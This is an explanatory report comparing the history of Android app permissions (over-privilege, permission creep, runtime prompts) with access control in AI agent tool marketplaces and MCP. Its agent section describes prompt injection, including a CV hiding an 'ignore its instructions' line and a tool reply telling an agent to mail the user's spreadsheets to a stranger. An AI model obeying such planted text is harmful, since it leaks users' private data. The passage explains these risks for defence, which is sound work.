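# What Mobile App Permission History Predicts for AI Agent Tool Marketplaces

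## How apps and agent tools get permission

A permission is a named right, such as reading contacts or sending mail, that software must have before the system lets it act. Most people know permissions from phone prompts that ask whether an app may use the camera or microphone. Since Google launched Android in 2008, researchers have measured how much access phone apps request, how users respond, and what happens when Google or Apple changes the rules.

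AI agents raise the same problem. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, which are programs that do things like search the web, read a mailbox or write a file. Third parties supply many of these tools through tool marketplaces, meaning any store, directory or registry where users or agents get third-party tools or skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular job. Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

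Researchers found early phone apps that requested more access than they used and, later, MCP servers with wide access to the machines they run on. This similarity suggests that the history of app permissions may help predict what will happen in agent tool marketplaces. How much it helps depends on how each system grants access, and the two systems differ most in who does the checking.

### One request on a phone

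A weather app that shows the local forecast needs internet access and the phone's approximate location. Its developer must declare both in the manifest, a file included in every Android app. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) reproduces part of WhatsApp's manifest, which declares access to the camera, the phone's state and the internet on one line each.

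What happens next depends on the permission's protection level, Android's rating of how sensitive the access is. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, Google's guide for app makers, lists four levels.

| Protection level | Who grants the permission | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The system, automatically at installation | Internet access, changing the wallpaper |
| Dangerous | The user, in a prompt while the app runs | Location, contacts, microphone |
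| Signature | The system, if the app carries the same signing certificate as the app or operating system that defines the permission | Services such as autofill and VPN |
| Appop ("special") | The user, with a switch in the system settings | Drawing over other apps |

So the weather app gets internet access without asking but has to ask for the user's location. It asks through a runtime prompt, a request that the user sees when the software first needs a particular kind of access. Up to Android 5.1, users granted dangerous permissions when they installed or updated an app, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions*. These were install-time permissions, which the user approves once, as a whole, when installing the software. A user who objected to one permission could only cancel the installation.

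Android checks permissions outside the app's own process, because an app can get around any check inside it. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) traced what happens in Android 2.2 when an app calls a protected function. A library in the app's process forwards the call to a separate system process, which checks whether the app holds the permission before doing the work. For a few permissions, including internet access, the Linux kernel does the checking instead. The Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules require phone makers to enforce every permission, and "no permissions may be omitted, altered, or ignored".

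Android grants a permission to the whole app, so once the user agrees to share their location with the weather app for the forecast, an advertising library built into the app can read it too. The permission check also doesn't consider what the app will use the location for, or control where the app sends it.

### One request through an agent

Now suppose the user types a sentence instead: "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet." The example comes from Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, who use it to trace how an agent runs. The application that runs the agent and connects it to tools is the host. The user has already connected the host to two MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the protocol, one for weather and one for spreadsheets. The request then takes these steps:

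1. The host asks each server for its tools. In the sample exchange in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server returns a tool with the name "get_weather", a one-line description, and a schema according to which the tool takes a location as text.
2. The host puts these descriptions into the model's prompt, together with the user's sentence and whatever it has stored about the user, such as a home town.
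3. The model produces a structured call, for example "get_weather" with the location New York, and the host sends the call to the server.
4. The server runs its own code and returns a result. The host adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, until the model signals that the task is complete or reaches a limit on steps.

The tool's entry has no field that names a permission. The closest thing is a set of optional labels that a developer can use to mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. In a March 2026 blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote that a server can use the read-only label and still delete the user's files. They describe the labels as hints, and the specification requires hosts to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server.

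That leaves the host to ask the user. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that a human be able to refuse tool calls, but doesn't require it: the standard uses SHOULD, which marks a recommendation, rather than MUST, which marks a requirement. Under its statement of principles, hosts must obtain consent before they invoke any tool, but that "must" is lower-case, so by the document's own rule it isn't binding. The maintainers concede that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". An MCP host that never asks its user anything can therefore still comply with the standard, whereas Android's equivalent rule binds every phone maker.

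Skills differ even more from the phone model. Pirch and colleagues point out that an agent cannot execute a skill the way it executes a tool. A skill describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

### Scopes and tokens

When the server finally acts, it acts with whatever rights it has, and these come from one of two places.

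A server that reaches an online account usually holds an access token. Before tokens, a user who wanted one service to work with another often handed over a password. This gave the service full access to the account, and the user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which cut off every other service using it too. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, describes a token in its draft *OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021) as a credential with a set scope and lifetime. Scope is the range of actions the token allows. For example, a calendar token might permit reading events but not deleting them. The common type is a bearer token, which anyone who obtains it can use.

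Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, the host should request only the scopes it needs for an agent's token. It requests the scopes the server names when rejecting the first request or, if the server names none, every scope on the server's published list. The protocol's maintainers intend that list to contain only the bare minimum, but the server's developer writes it. When a later call needs more access, the host requests a new token that combines the old scopes with the new ones. Access therefore grows as work goes on, and the procedure has no step that reduces it.

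All of this is optional for people who build on MCP, and it does not apply to a server that runs on the user's computer and talks directly to the host. Such a server takes its credentials from the machine's settings. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* guide warns that, unless the host confines it, the server runs with the same privileges as the software that launched it. The guide recommends a sandbox, which would isolate the server from the rest of the machine, but does not require one. Without a sandbox, a weather server could read the user's documents and saved keys, whereas a weather app on Android can by default open only its own files.

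### Access requested, used and needed

Three sets help distinguish claims about "too much access." For any piece of software, let R be the access it requests, U the access its code uses, and N the access the user's task needs. Suppose the weather app's manifest also lists contacts and the microphone. The developer left the microphone in the manifest after abandoning a planned voice search. An advertising library in the app uses the contacts permission to upload the address book.

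| Access | Requested (R) | Used (U) | Needed (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | yes | yes | yes |
| Approximate location | yes | yes | yes |
| Contacts | yes | yes | no |
| Microphone | yes | no | no |

The microphone falls in R minus U because the app requests it but doesn't use it. This does no harm today, but an attacker who took over the app could use the microphone. The developer can fix the problem by deleting one line. The contacts fall in U minus N because the app uses them but doesn't need them. Each upload is a loss of privacy, and the developer would have to give something up, probably income, to end it. Both break the principle of least privilege, that software should have only the access its task needs, and writers call the app over-privileged in either case. A figure for "over-privileged" software is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test the researchers applied.

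Most tests find only the unused microphone permission. Felt and colleagues built a tool, Stowaway, that reads the permissions an app requests (R) from its manifest. It works out the permissions the app uses (U) by listing the system functions that the compiled code calls and looking up the permission each one needs. It then flags any permission in R that is not in U. Stowaway can wrongly flag a permission if the lookup table is incomplete, and it can miss an unused one if only code that never runs needs it. It does not flag the contacts upload, because the code does read the contacts.

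Neither counting the permissions in manifests, which gives only the size of R, nor scanning code alone can detect either fault. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the source code of MCP servers for calls that touch files, memory, the network or system processes. This measures U, but there was no declared list of permissions, and so no R to compare it with. A file call in a server's code may be proper, since a server that searches documents has to read files.

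To find U minus N, someone has to decide what the task needs, and no file records that. Researchers can estimate it from sources such as the app's store description, the access that is enough for similar apps, or what users say they expect. Definitions of least privilege also differ. Google's guide limits an app to the data required for the action the user invokes, while Solanki and colleagues use the looser standard of the app's functionality. Under that standard, a developer who counts advertising as functionality could defend the contacts upload.

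Agents make all three sets harder to determine. For a local server without a sandbox, R is effectively everything the user's account on that computer can do. U depends partly on which calls the model chooses. N changes with each user request, so a tool that deletes calendar events can be necessary for one request and unnecessary for the next.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. He explains that this can work because a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far,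 with no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's data. Developers can make an attack less likely, for instance by marking outside text as data, but he doubts that they will ever prevent it entirely.

Security engineers have long called the wider problem the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate access. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) took the idea from events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain how it happened. A compiler had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not touch. It also let users name a file for debugging output. When a user named the billing file, the system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

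The agent in the forecast example could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the weather server's reply includes an instruction to mail the user's spreadsheets to a stranger, and the user has also connected a mail tool. If the model follows the instruction, every check passes, because the token is valid, its scope covers sending mail, and the user connected the tool. The weather server never had permission to send mail, and an audit of its R and U would find nothing wrong.

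For this reason, the MCP maintainers assess risk across a whole session rather than tool by tool. They use a test from the software developer Simon Willison, who calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". A session can combine all three even if each comes from a different server. A successful injection makes an agent use access beyond N but within R, so R limits the damage. In the worst case David C describes, the attacker effectively has direct access to the tools. Unused access is therefore a more serious risk for an agent than for a weather app, whose code does not follow instructions in the forecasts it displays.

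### Who gains from broad access

Platform operators, such as Google and Apple on phones and the companies behind agent hosts and marketplaces, attract more apps and tools when they ask less of developers, because every required form is a reason to build elsewhere. The MCP maintainers say that optional labels kept the barrier low for people who write servers, but acknowledge that many servers ship without any labels as a result.

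Developers benefit from requesting broad permissions. If they add a feature later, they don't need a second request, which would interrupt the user and might be refused. The data can also be worth money, since advertisers use device identifiers to follow people across apps. The maintainers report that many developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes instead.

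Giving apps and agents access is convenient for users. Pirch and colleagues observe that an agent's usefulness depends closely on how much it supports. An assistant that cannot open the calendar, for example, cannot arrange a meeting. But users also bear most of the loss when access goes wrong, usually long after they agreed to it.

Attackers exploit whatever the other three have left open. On a phone, they generally have to get their own code onto the device or break into an app that is already there, and either way they are limited to that app's permissions. With an agent, they can sometimes succeed just by writing a sentence where the agent will read it.

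## Install-time permissions, 2008–2015

### The case for a list before installation

For Android's first seven years, Google relied mostly on users to control what apps could access. Apple inspected iPhone apps by hand before selling them, and in 2011 the iPhone asked users about only one kind of access, their location. In *A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models*, Au, Zhou and colleagues (2011) counted 75 permissions that outside developers could request on Android, compared with 24 on BlackBerry and 15 on Windows Phone 7. Anyone who paid $25 could publish in the Android Market, now Google Play.

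On the last page before installation, Google showed users a list of the permissions an app requested, rather than inspecting the app itself. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), quote the list's stated purpose, to "inform the user of the capabilities [their] applications have". Google asked before installation rather than during use because it expected that people who saw too many prompts would start pressing OK on all of them.

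The permission list could discipline developers only if some users noticed an excessive request, understood it, and cancelled the install or at least complained in a review. The developer then had to see installs fall and trace the fall to the permission. Facebook, which had a similar system for apps on its own site, told developers that apps with fewer permissions got more installs. If that also held on Android, developers would have trimmed their requests over time.

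### One app in three asked for too much

In 2011, Felt and colleagues built a tool called Stowaway to check whether developers requested permissions their apps didn't use. Stowaway depends on a table showing which permission each Android function requires, and Google had never published a complete one. Google's documentation for Android 2.2 gave the permission for only 78 functions.

The researchers therefore built the table by experiment. They altered Android to log every permission check, then ran as many of its 16,732 functions as they could. Randoop, a test generator that automatically strings function calls together, covered 60% of them. A second tool, whose tests the researchers could edit by hand, raised this to 85%, and to nearly 100% in the parts of Android that check permissions. To verify the table's entries, they ran each test with and without the permission. An entry was correct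 if the call worked only with the permission.

The finished table had 1,259 functions that check a permission, sixteen times as many as Google's documentation listed. Six of the documentation's 78 entries were wrong, according to the tests. One of the six named a permission that does not exist, and five apps in the sample requested it.

The sample came from the Android Market in October 2010 and consisted of 764 of the most popular free apps, 100 popular paid apps and 100 recent free ones. The researchers set aside 24 apps to develop Stowaway and checked 40 of the remaining 940 by hand. Stowaway flagged 42 permissions in 18 of those 40 apps, and the researchers confirmed 39 of the 42. It flagged 323 of the other 900 apps, or 35.8%.

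That figure is probably a little high, because Stowaway has trouble with apps that choose which function to call while they are running. Among the 795 apps where it could follow every such call, it flagged 32.7%, or about 30% after allowing for false alarms.

Most of the flagged apps requested few unnecessary permissions. Of the flagged apps among the 795, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 6% had more than four, which is about 18% and 2% of all 795. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege but sometimes failing, and that a permission list shown at installation could therefore work.

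### Requests grew from version to version

A sample from one month cannot show whether developers removed permissions over time. *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions, covering at least three years for each app. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Changes in Android itself accounted for less than 2% of these additions and removals. About two thirds of the increases included at least one permission that Android rates as dangerous.

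Wei and colleagues also ran Stowaway on every version. They report that 25.2% of the apps were over-privileged throughout and 19.6% became so, for a total of 44.8%. Another 11.6% stopped being over-privileged.

The rise from one third to 44.8% is not reliable evidence of a trend. Wei and colleagues started from lists of top free apps and kept only those with a release in every year from 2009 to 2012, so their apps were unusually popular and frequently updated. Stowaway may also have overcounted, because Felt and colleagues built its table for Android 2.2 and Google kept adding permissions after that. The permission for near-field communication, the short-range radio used for contactless payment, was added in the next release and is one of the five that apps most often added as they became over-privileged. Unless Wei and colleagues extended the table, Stowaway would have flagged that permission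 even in apps that used it, so part of the 19.6% may be measurement error.

They found a higher rate, 66.1%, among apps that phone makers install before sale. Users never see a permission list for these apps and usually cannot remove them. One of them, HTCLogger, stored account names, call data and location without encryption, where any app with internet access could read them. The gap between 66.1% and 44.8% is weak evidence of the list's effect, because phone makers also add their own functions and permissions to Android, which a table built mainly from the standard system could easily miss.

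The largest study of permission creep, the growth of permission requests from version to version, is Taylor and Martinovic's *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (2016). They took seven snapshots of the store between October 2014 and June 2016, the last covering about two million available apps, and counted only dangerous permissions. In a typical quarter, 86% of apps were not updated. Of those that were, 13.2% (about 25,000 apps) added at least one dangerous permission, 7.9% removed at least one, and the rest changed none.

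Those averages span the release of Android 6.0 in October 2015, which replaced the list with runtime prompts. The quarterly figures look different on either side of it. (The shares removing permissions follow by subtraction from the shares that Taylor and Martinovic give.)

| Quarter ending | Updated apps adding permissions | Updated apps removing permissions |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 11.8% | 6.0% |
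| September 2015 | 16.2% | 5.6% |
| December 2015 | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| March 2016 | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| June 2016 | 11.7% | 9.8% |

In the two quarters before the change, apps that added permissions outnumbered apps that removed them by about 2.4 to 1. In the three quarters after it, the ratio was about 1.4 to 1. Two quarters is a short baseline and there is no comparison group, but the earlier ratio is still a better estimate for the install-time years than the overall average.

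Permission counts grew most among popular apps. Apps with more than a million downloads went from an average of 5.1 dangerous permissions to 5.5, while those with under a thousand went from 3.47 to 3.50. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite order, but the averages and the statistical test agree with each other.) In a random sample of 20,000 apps, 18% of those with more than a million downloads added permissions, compared with 5% of the others. The difference may arise because popular apps were updated more often, which the test does not account for.

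Taylor and Martinovic measured only permission requests. A new permission may serve a new feature that users wanted, so their figures show that access grew, but not whether the added access was necessary.

### Few users read the list

The other half of the theory concerned users. In September 2011 Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements, and a month later they watched 25 others at a coffee shop in the San Francisco area. The second study tested attention more carefully. Each participant had to find and install a coupons app on their own phone while thinking aloud. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention permissions or that they worked on security. After the participant passed the page with the permission list, the researchers asked what had been on it.

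| What the participant did | Number of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the permissions | 4 | 17% |
| Did not look, but knew the list existed | 10 | 42% |
| Did not know the list existed | 10 | 42% |

Four people is a small number, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5% to 37%. But the survey found nearly the same rate, with 17.5% of respondents reporting that they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the ten participants who knew about the list but ignored it, three volunteered that they used to read it.

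Users' understanding of permissions was worse than their attention to them. Each survey respondent answered three questions, from a set of eleven, about what a permission allows, and only 8 of 302 (2.6%) got all three right. The marking was strict, since an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong one, and 53% of all answers included at least one correct option. But the coffee-shop participants, when asked to explain the permissions of an app they already used, described only 39% of them correctly on average. When asked whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge, 9 of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

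The wording caused some of these misunderstandings. Android grouped permissions under headings in large type, and people read the heading instead of the permission below it. The permission to make phone calls came under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app place calls. Others could not tell what an app was unable to do, because that requires knowing which permissions are missing from the list. One participant with some experience writing Android apps got the text-message question wrong for this reason.

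Some people did act on the list. In the survey, 57% claimed to have turned down an app because of its permissions, but the question came after the quiz, which may have prompted that answer. When the researchers asked for details in the coffee shop, 5 of 25 participants could give them, and two of those five understood almost nothing on the list. Only two of the 25 had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and cancelled an installation over them.

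On a web-standards mailing list in February 2012, one participant called Android's permission model "a joke" and said everyone clicked through the requests because every app asked for a bundle of permissions and would not run without them. Felt (2012) disagreed, replying that about 60% of people looked at the permissions at least occasionally and about 20% had avoided an app because of them. In the user study, 22 of the 25 participants read reviews before installing, and six had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. This suggests that a few careful users might protect many others by warning them.

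The record of permission requests shows little evidence that user reviews limited the permissions that apps requested. Apps with many users, and therefore many reviewers, should have faced the most pressure, yet they added the most permissions. Akanji (2026) calls the result "symbolic consent".

### Mistakes and motives

Felt and colleagues found that developers often requested unnecessary permissions because they were confused. An Android app can have another app do a task for it, such as opening the phone's camera app to take a picture, and then only the camera app needs the camera permission. Many developers did not know this. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% were opening the camera app in this way. Other developers confused permissions with similar names or copied advice from message boards. In May 2011, the third Google result for one common network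 message gave the wrong permission for it. Some developers also left in a permission for faking the phone's location, which is useful only in testing.

Several of these errors did not benefit the developer. Among over-privileged apps, 9% requested permissions that Android reserves for phone makers and silently denies to everyone else. *Curbing Android Permission Creep* (Vidas, Christin and Cranor, 2011) found that more than 4% of 34,000 free apps listed the same permission twice, which gives an app no extra access.

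Au and colleagues attributed unnecessary permission requests to poor documentation rather than to Android changing too fast for developers to follow. Google issued a new version about every three months, with four permission changes on average, but few of the permissions that developers most often requested unnecessarily had changed. An app breaks if it lacks a permission it needs but still works if it has extra ones, so a developer in doubt adds the permission.

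Google's rules also gave developers a reason to request permissions before they needed them. Android updated an app automatically unless the new version requested more permissions, in which case the user had to approve the update. Vidas and colleagues list expected future use among the causes of unnecessary requests, along with laziness and lack of understanding. Nobody has measured how common requesting permissions early was. Stowaway cannot distinguish a permission saved for later from one requested by mistake, and all of these researchers inferred motives from code and manifests without asking developers.

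The evidence of a motive is much stronger for advertising. Developers of free apps earned money by including an advertising company's library, a package of ready-made code that fetched and displayed ads. Taylor (2017) notes that a library shares its host app's permissions, and that developers sometimes have to declare more just to support it.

In *AdDroid*, Pearce, Felt and colleagues (2012) separated advertising code from the rest of the code in 964 apps, a sample with the same make-up as Stowaway's. They found an advertising library in 49% of the apps, and in 46% of those, the library needed a permission that the rest of the app did not. Of the 361 apps that requested the user's location, a third used it only for ads.

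Stowaway would not flag any of those location requests or the weather app's contacts upload. The conclusion that developers were trying to follow least privilege therefore applies to unused permissions, but not to those that an advertiser used and the user did not need, which were the ones that let data leave the phone.

Book, Pridgen and Wallach (2013) found in *Longitudinal Analysis of Android Ad Library Permissions* that, for most permissions, the share of advertising libraries able to use them rose over several years. They extracted 68 libraries from 114,000 free apps and dated each version by the earliest app that contained it. For AdMob, Google's own library, these dates differed from the published release dates by 18 days on average. Some libraries could read contacts, list the apps running on the phone, or obtain the user's account names, which for Google accounts are email addresses.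 A library could also check which permissions its host app held and use them.

Book and colleagues measured what the code could do, but did not check whether any app ran it. The most widely used libraries were also more restrained than the small ones. When Google removed one location call from AdMob in mid-2012, the share of installed libraries able to use precise location dropped sharply.

Taylor and Martinovic found thousands of apps that added a permission and removed it again within months. The most common was permission to write to the user's calendar, with 7,574 cases. They attributed this to confused developers and thought libraries an unlikely cause, because the permissions a library uses tend to stay constant or grow. But AdMob shows that a library can drop a permission, and 96.5% of the apps concerned were free. A library that briefly required calendar access would produce the same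 pattern.

They also found that free apps were more likely than paid ones to add permissions (4.8% versus 2.1% in their random sample). Advertising would produce that difference, but mistakes alone would not obviously do so. On balance, error explains most cases in which Stowaway found a single unused permission. Income better explains access to location and device identifiers, which posed more risk to users.

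### An illustrative model of the developer's choice

Au and colleagues describe the developer's position as an imbalance, in which the benefits of asking for too much are clear and the costs are not. A simple model makes this concrete. It is an illustration, and apart from one figure from the user study its numbers are invented. A developer asks for an extra permission when

V + S > (L × m) + (q × F)

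The left side is the gain, which is the expected value of the access (V) plus the effort saved by not working out whether the app needs it (S). The right side is the cost, where L is the number of installs lost, m is the income per install, q is the chance of a penalty and F is the cost of the penalty.

Suppose a free weather app would attract 100,000 installs and earn 10 cents from each, or $10,000 in all. The developer is considering requesting precise location, which the forecast does not need but which would raise advertising income by one cent per install. Requesting it would also save about $200 of work. Suppose also that 17% of people look at the permission list, as in the user study, and that 5% of those cancel because of this request.

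- The app loses 100,000 × 0.17 × 0.05 = 850 installs, which costs $85.
- The remaining 99,150 installs bring in about $990 of extra advertising income, so with the saved work the gain is about $1,190.
- The store imposes no penalty for asking, so q is zero.

The developer asks for the permission. Not asking would be the better choice only if about 10,900 people cancelled, which is 64% of everyone who reads the list. No plausible improvement in the list's wording would achieve that on its own.

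A developer who keeps a leftover permission that earns nothing gains only the $200 of saved work, and breaks even when 12% of readers cancel. Pressure from users could plausibly remove such permissions if developers knew about it, but they had little way of knowing. Au and colleagues found very little data on how permissions affected installs, so a developer would have had to guess L, and could easily have guessed zero.

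The model treats every request as a decision, even when a developer has only copied a line from a message board. It also omits the update rule, which would add to V for any developer planning new features.

The penalty is the term that could change the most. If the store removed apps for unnecessary requests, and removal cost this developer the original $10,000, a removal chance of about 11% would be enough to make asking unprofitable on average, even if users behaved the same way. In 2012 developers faced no such risk merely for asking, because Google did not review or restrict Android apps, according to Felt and colleagues that year.

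## Prompts at the moment of use, 2015–2020

### What Android 6 changed

Android 6.0 replaced the permission list in October 2015. Apps built for the new version had to request each kind of dangerous access while running, and users could refuse and still keep the app. For example, someone could refuse a weather app their location and type in a town name instead. Users who had agreed could withdraw access later in the phone's settings, though Solanki and colleagues note that they could do so only for a whole group of related permissions at once.

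Google let developers choose when to ask and whether to give a reason. Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, used software to run thousands of popular free apps from 2018 and 2019 and recorded 2,569 permission requests. About 70% appeared as soon as the app opened. The true share is probably lower, because the software could not get past login screens and missed requests deeper inside apps. Even so, many people saw the new prompts at a moment not very different from installation, before they had tried to do anything in the app.

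Apple had made a similar change to the iPhone in 2012. *Delaying Informed Consent* (Mayya and Viswanathan, 2019) reports that Apple required every app to follow the new rules to run on the latest version of iOS. The iPhone also shows the developer's reason inside the system's own prompt, whereas an Android developer who wanted to give a reason had to build a separate message.

Google moved more slowly because Android ran on such a wide range of hardware, and it gave developers about three years to adopt the prompts. Every Android app declares a target version, the release of Android it was built for. An app with an older target still received all its permissions at installation, even on a phone running Android 6, and its developer could add features and fix bugs without changing the target.

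### One answer for a whole group

Google sorted the dangerous permissions into nine groups, such as contacts, phone and storage. Once a user gave an app one permission in a group, Android granted any others from that group that a later version of the app requested, without a new prompt. Google again wanted to avoid showing people too many prompts.

*Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) gives the example of an app that reads text messages to pick up login codes. If an update adds permission to send messages, Android grants it without asking the user, because both permissions belong to the SMS group. A criminal who bought or broke into the app could then send messages to premium-rate numbers.

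Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps*, examined 2.87 million app releases and found that more than 17% of apps requested new dangerous permissions that Android granted automatically. The apps' code used over 56% of these permissions. Calciati and colleagues also inspected some apps by hand and found cases that leaked precise location, contacts, call history and emails under permissions the user had never approved. Most research on permissions examines only what apps request, so these cases are unusual in showing data leaving the phone.

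Akanji and colleagues repeated the count on a larger collection, covering 2013 to 2025, and got almost the same rate, 17.0% (381,026 of 2,244,575 apps with more than one version). They compared the manifests of successive versions and flagged an app if the later one added a permission from a group that the earlier one already used. The count overstates how often phones granted extra permissions silently, because Android does not do this if the user refused the first request. Some of the versions also predate Android 6. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by updating test apps on phones running Android 16, which silently granted the extra permission in all nine groups.

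Most apps that gained access this way were ordinary. Antivirus engines flagged 1.6% of them as malware, versus 1.3% of all the apps compared, and the difference nearly disappeared when Akanji and colleagues controlled for the number of permissions each app requested. The number of apps gaining access this way fell from about 22,000 in 2016 to between 500 and 2,700 a year in 2022–2024.

The researchers also wrote an app that notifies the user whenever an update silently gains access. On one phone with 214 apps, it sent 23 notifications in 96 days, or about one every four days. This suggests that prompt fatigue is a weak reason not to notify users.

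### Developers who put off the change

Mayya and Viswanathan used the three-year window to test how much developers valued blanket consent. They installed 13,599 of the most downloaded Android apps on emulators, programs that imitate a phone, and updated them every month from April 2016 to March 2018. They wrote a scanner that recorded each app's target Android version and the permissions it requested.

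They also had to determine which permissions each app needed, the set called N earlier. They sorted apps with similar store descriptions, such as navigation apps, into small groups and counted a permission as essential if more than 75% of the group requested it. This test is rough because it counts unneeded permissions as essential when most apps in a group request them, and counts a permission for an unusual but useful feature as non-essential. The average app requested 3.46 dangerous permissions, of which 2.71 were non-essential by this measure.

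Developers whose apps requested more dangerous permissions, relative to normal ones, were less likely to upgrade to Android 6. Only the non-essential permissions had this effect. Among single permissions, the call log had the largest effect. By the published coefficients, apps that requested it had 59% lower odds of upgrading. The odds were 49% lower for apps that read the phone's status and identity, and 39% higher for apps that requested the camera. People usually notice when an app uses the camera, but not when it reads the call log. Apps that requested contacts were an exception to this pattern and upgraded slightly sooner.

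A general slowness to update does not explain why developers who ask for too much delayed the later upgrade. Mayya and Viswanathan ran a falsification test by repeating their analysis on the earlier move to Android 5.0 and 5.1, which kept install-time permissions and so should not have caused the same delay. There, apps with more dangerous permissions upgraded slightly sooner than others.

The test has a weakness, because Android 5 offered new abilities that data-hungry developers would want, such as reading which apps a person had used. It also cannot rule out that developers delayed because of the work involved. To move to Android 6, they had to rewrite their apps to handle refusals, with more work for each additional permission, while Android 5 required no such rewriting. The difference between essential and non-essential permissions is better evidence against this explanation. Both kinds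 take the same amount of rewriting, but only the non-essential ones predicted delay.

Mayya and Viswanathan then found that upgrading to runtime prompts led developers to trim their permission requests slightly. They paired 2,628 apps that upgraded with 2,628 similar apps that had not, and compared how each set changed. Upgraded apps dropped an average of 0.163 non-essential permissions, or 6%, and kept their essential ones. A second comparison used only control apps that would upgrade later, which makes the two sets more alike, and found a drop of 0.043, or less than 2%.

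Users' ratings rose by only about 0.004 of a star after an app upgraded, and apps that upgraded late gained less. The version published in *Management Science*, Mayya and Viswanathan (2025), adds that apps that delayed the upgrade lost a significant number of downloads, and that frequent updates without the upgrade made up only part of the loss. Apps that carried advertising and requested too many permissions were more likely to delay.

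*To Upgrade, or Not to Upgrade?*, a summary from Mayya's business school, NYU Stern, attributes the losses to two causes. Google's store reduced the visibility of apps that had not upgraded, and users increasingly noticed when an app gave them no chance to refuse. In the model of the developer's choice above, the reduced visibility is the penalty term, which was zero in the install-time years. Many developers still delayed upgrading, either because the data was worth more to them than the lost downloads or because they did not know about the penalty. NYU Stern urges platforms to make sure developers know about it.

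### Deadlines close the route

By 2018, targeting an older version of Android was a well-known way for apps to get around Google's newer rules. *Your new app on the Play Store must target API level 26* (2018), from the Android enthusiast news site XDA Developers, explained that this let apps avoid permission prompts and limits on notifications and background activity.

In December 2017, Google announced that apps in its store would have to target a minimum version of Android, starting with 8.0 (Cunningham, 2017, *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come*). Apps that targeted Android 6.0 or later had to use runtime prompts, so every app that met the new minimum had to use them.

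| Deadline | Rule on Google Play |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | New apps must target Android 8.0 or higher |
| 1 November 2018 | Updates to existing apps must target Android 8.0 or higher |
| August 2019 | New apps must target Android 9 or higher |
| November 2019 | Updates to existing apps must target Android 9 or higher |

The November deadline, which Google (2018) confirmed a few weeks beforehand, took effect just over three years after the release of Android 6. According to Google's *Expanding target API level requirements in 2019* (2019), more than 150,000 apps added support for runtime permissions during 2018. Google did not separate the apps that did so because of the deadlines from those that would have done so anyway.

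The deadlines applied only to developers who published new apps or updates. An app that received no updates could stay in the store with its old target and blanket consent. This exemption was large because most apps went without an update in a typical quarter. Developers could keep install-time permissions after 2018 by no longer updating their apps, but few commercially active developers would choose that.

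### One request in six refused

With prompts in place, researchers could record real decisions. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) ran the largest study, *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, and recruited people in ten countries and territories through online advertisements. Participants installed an app called PrivaDroid on their own phones, and those who kept it for 30 days received $10. Between November 2019 and May 2020, 1,719 people completed the study. PrivaDroid logged 36,152 permission decisions and followed 30% of them with a short survey.

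Participants refused access in 16.7% of decisions. The microphone had the highest refusal rate, at 30%, followed by the calendar at 25% and contacts at 19%. Location and storage, two of the most requested permissions, had rates of 15% and 12%. About 8% of decisions took place in the settings menu, where 40% of changes withdrew access. Excluding the decisions made in settings, participants refused roughly 15% of prompts.

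An earlier study of 157 people in the United States had found that they refused 16% of permission requests. Cao and colleagues conclude that overall behaviour had barely changed in three years, but they compare that American figure with an average across several countries. Their American participants refused only 12.0% of requests, a quarter less than in the earlier study, while higher rates elsewhere, such as 25% in Argentina and 24% in Spain, raised the average. Among Americans, the refusal rate for location access fell from 15% to 8.5%, while the refusal rate for calendar access rose from 10% to 21.7%.

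All these rates probably understate how often people in general refuse. The participants had agreed to let an app monitor their phone use for a month in return for $10, and people who guard their privacy closely would be less likely to accept that offer.

### What an explanation does

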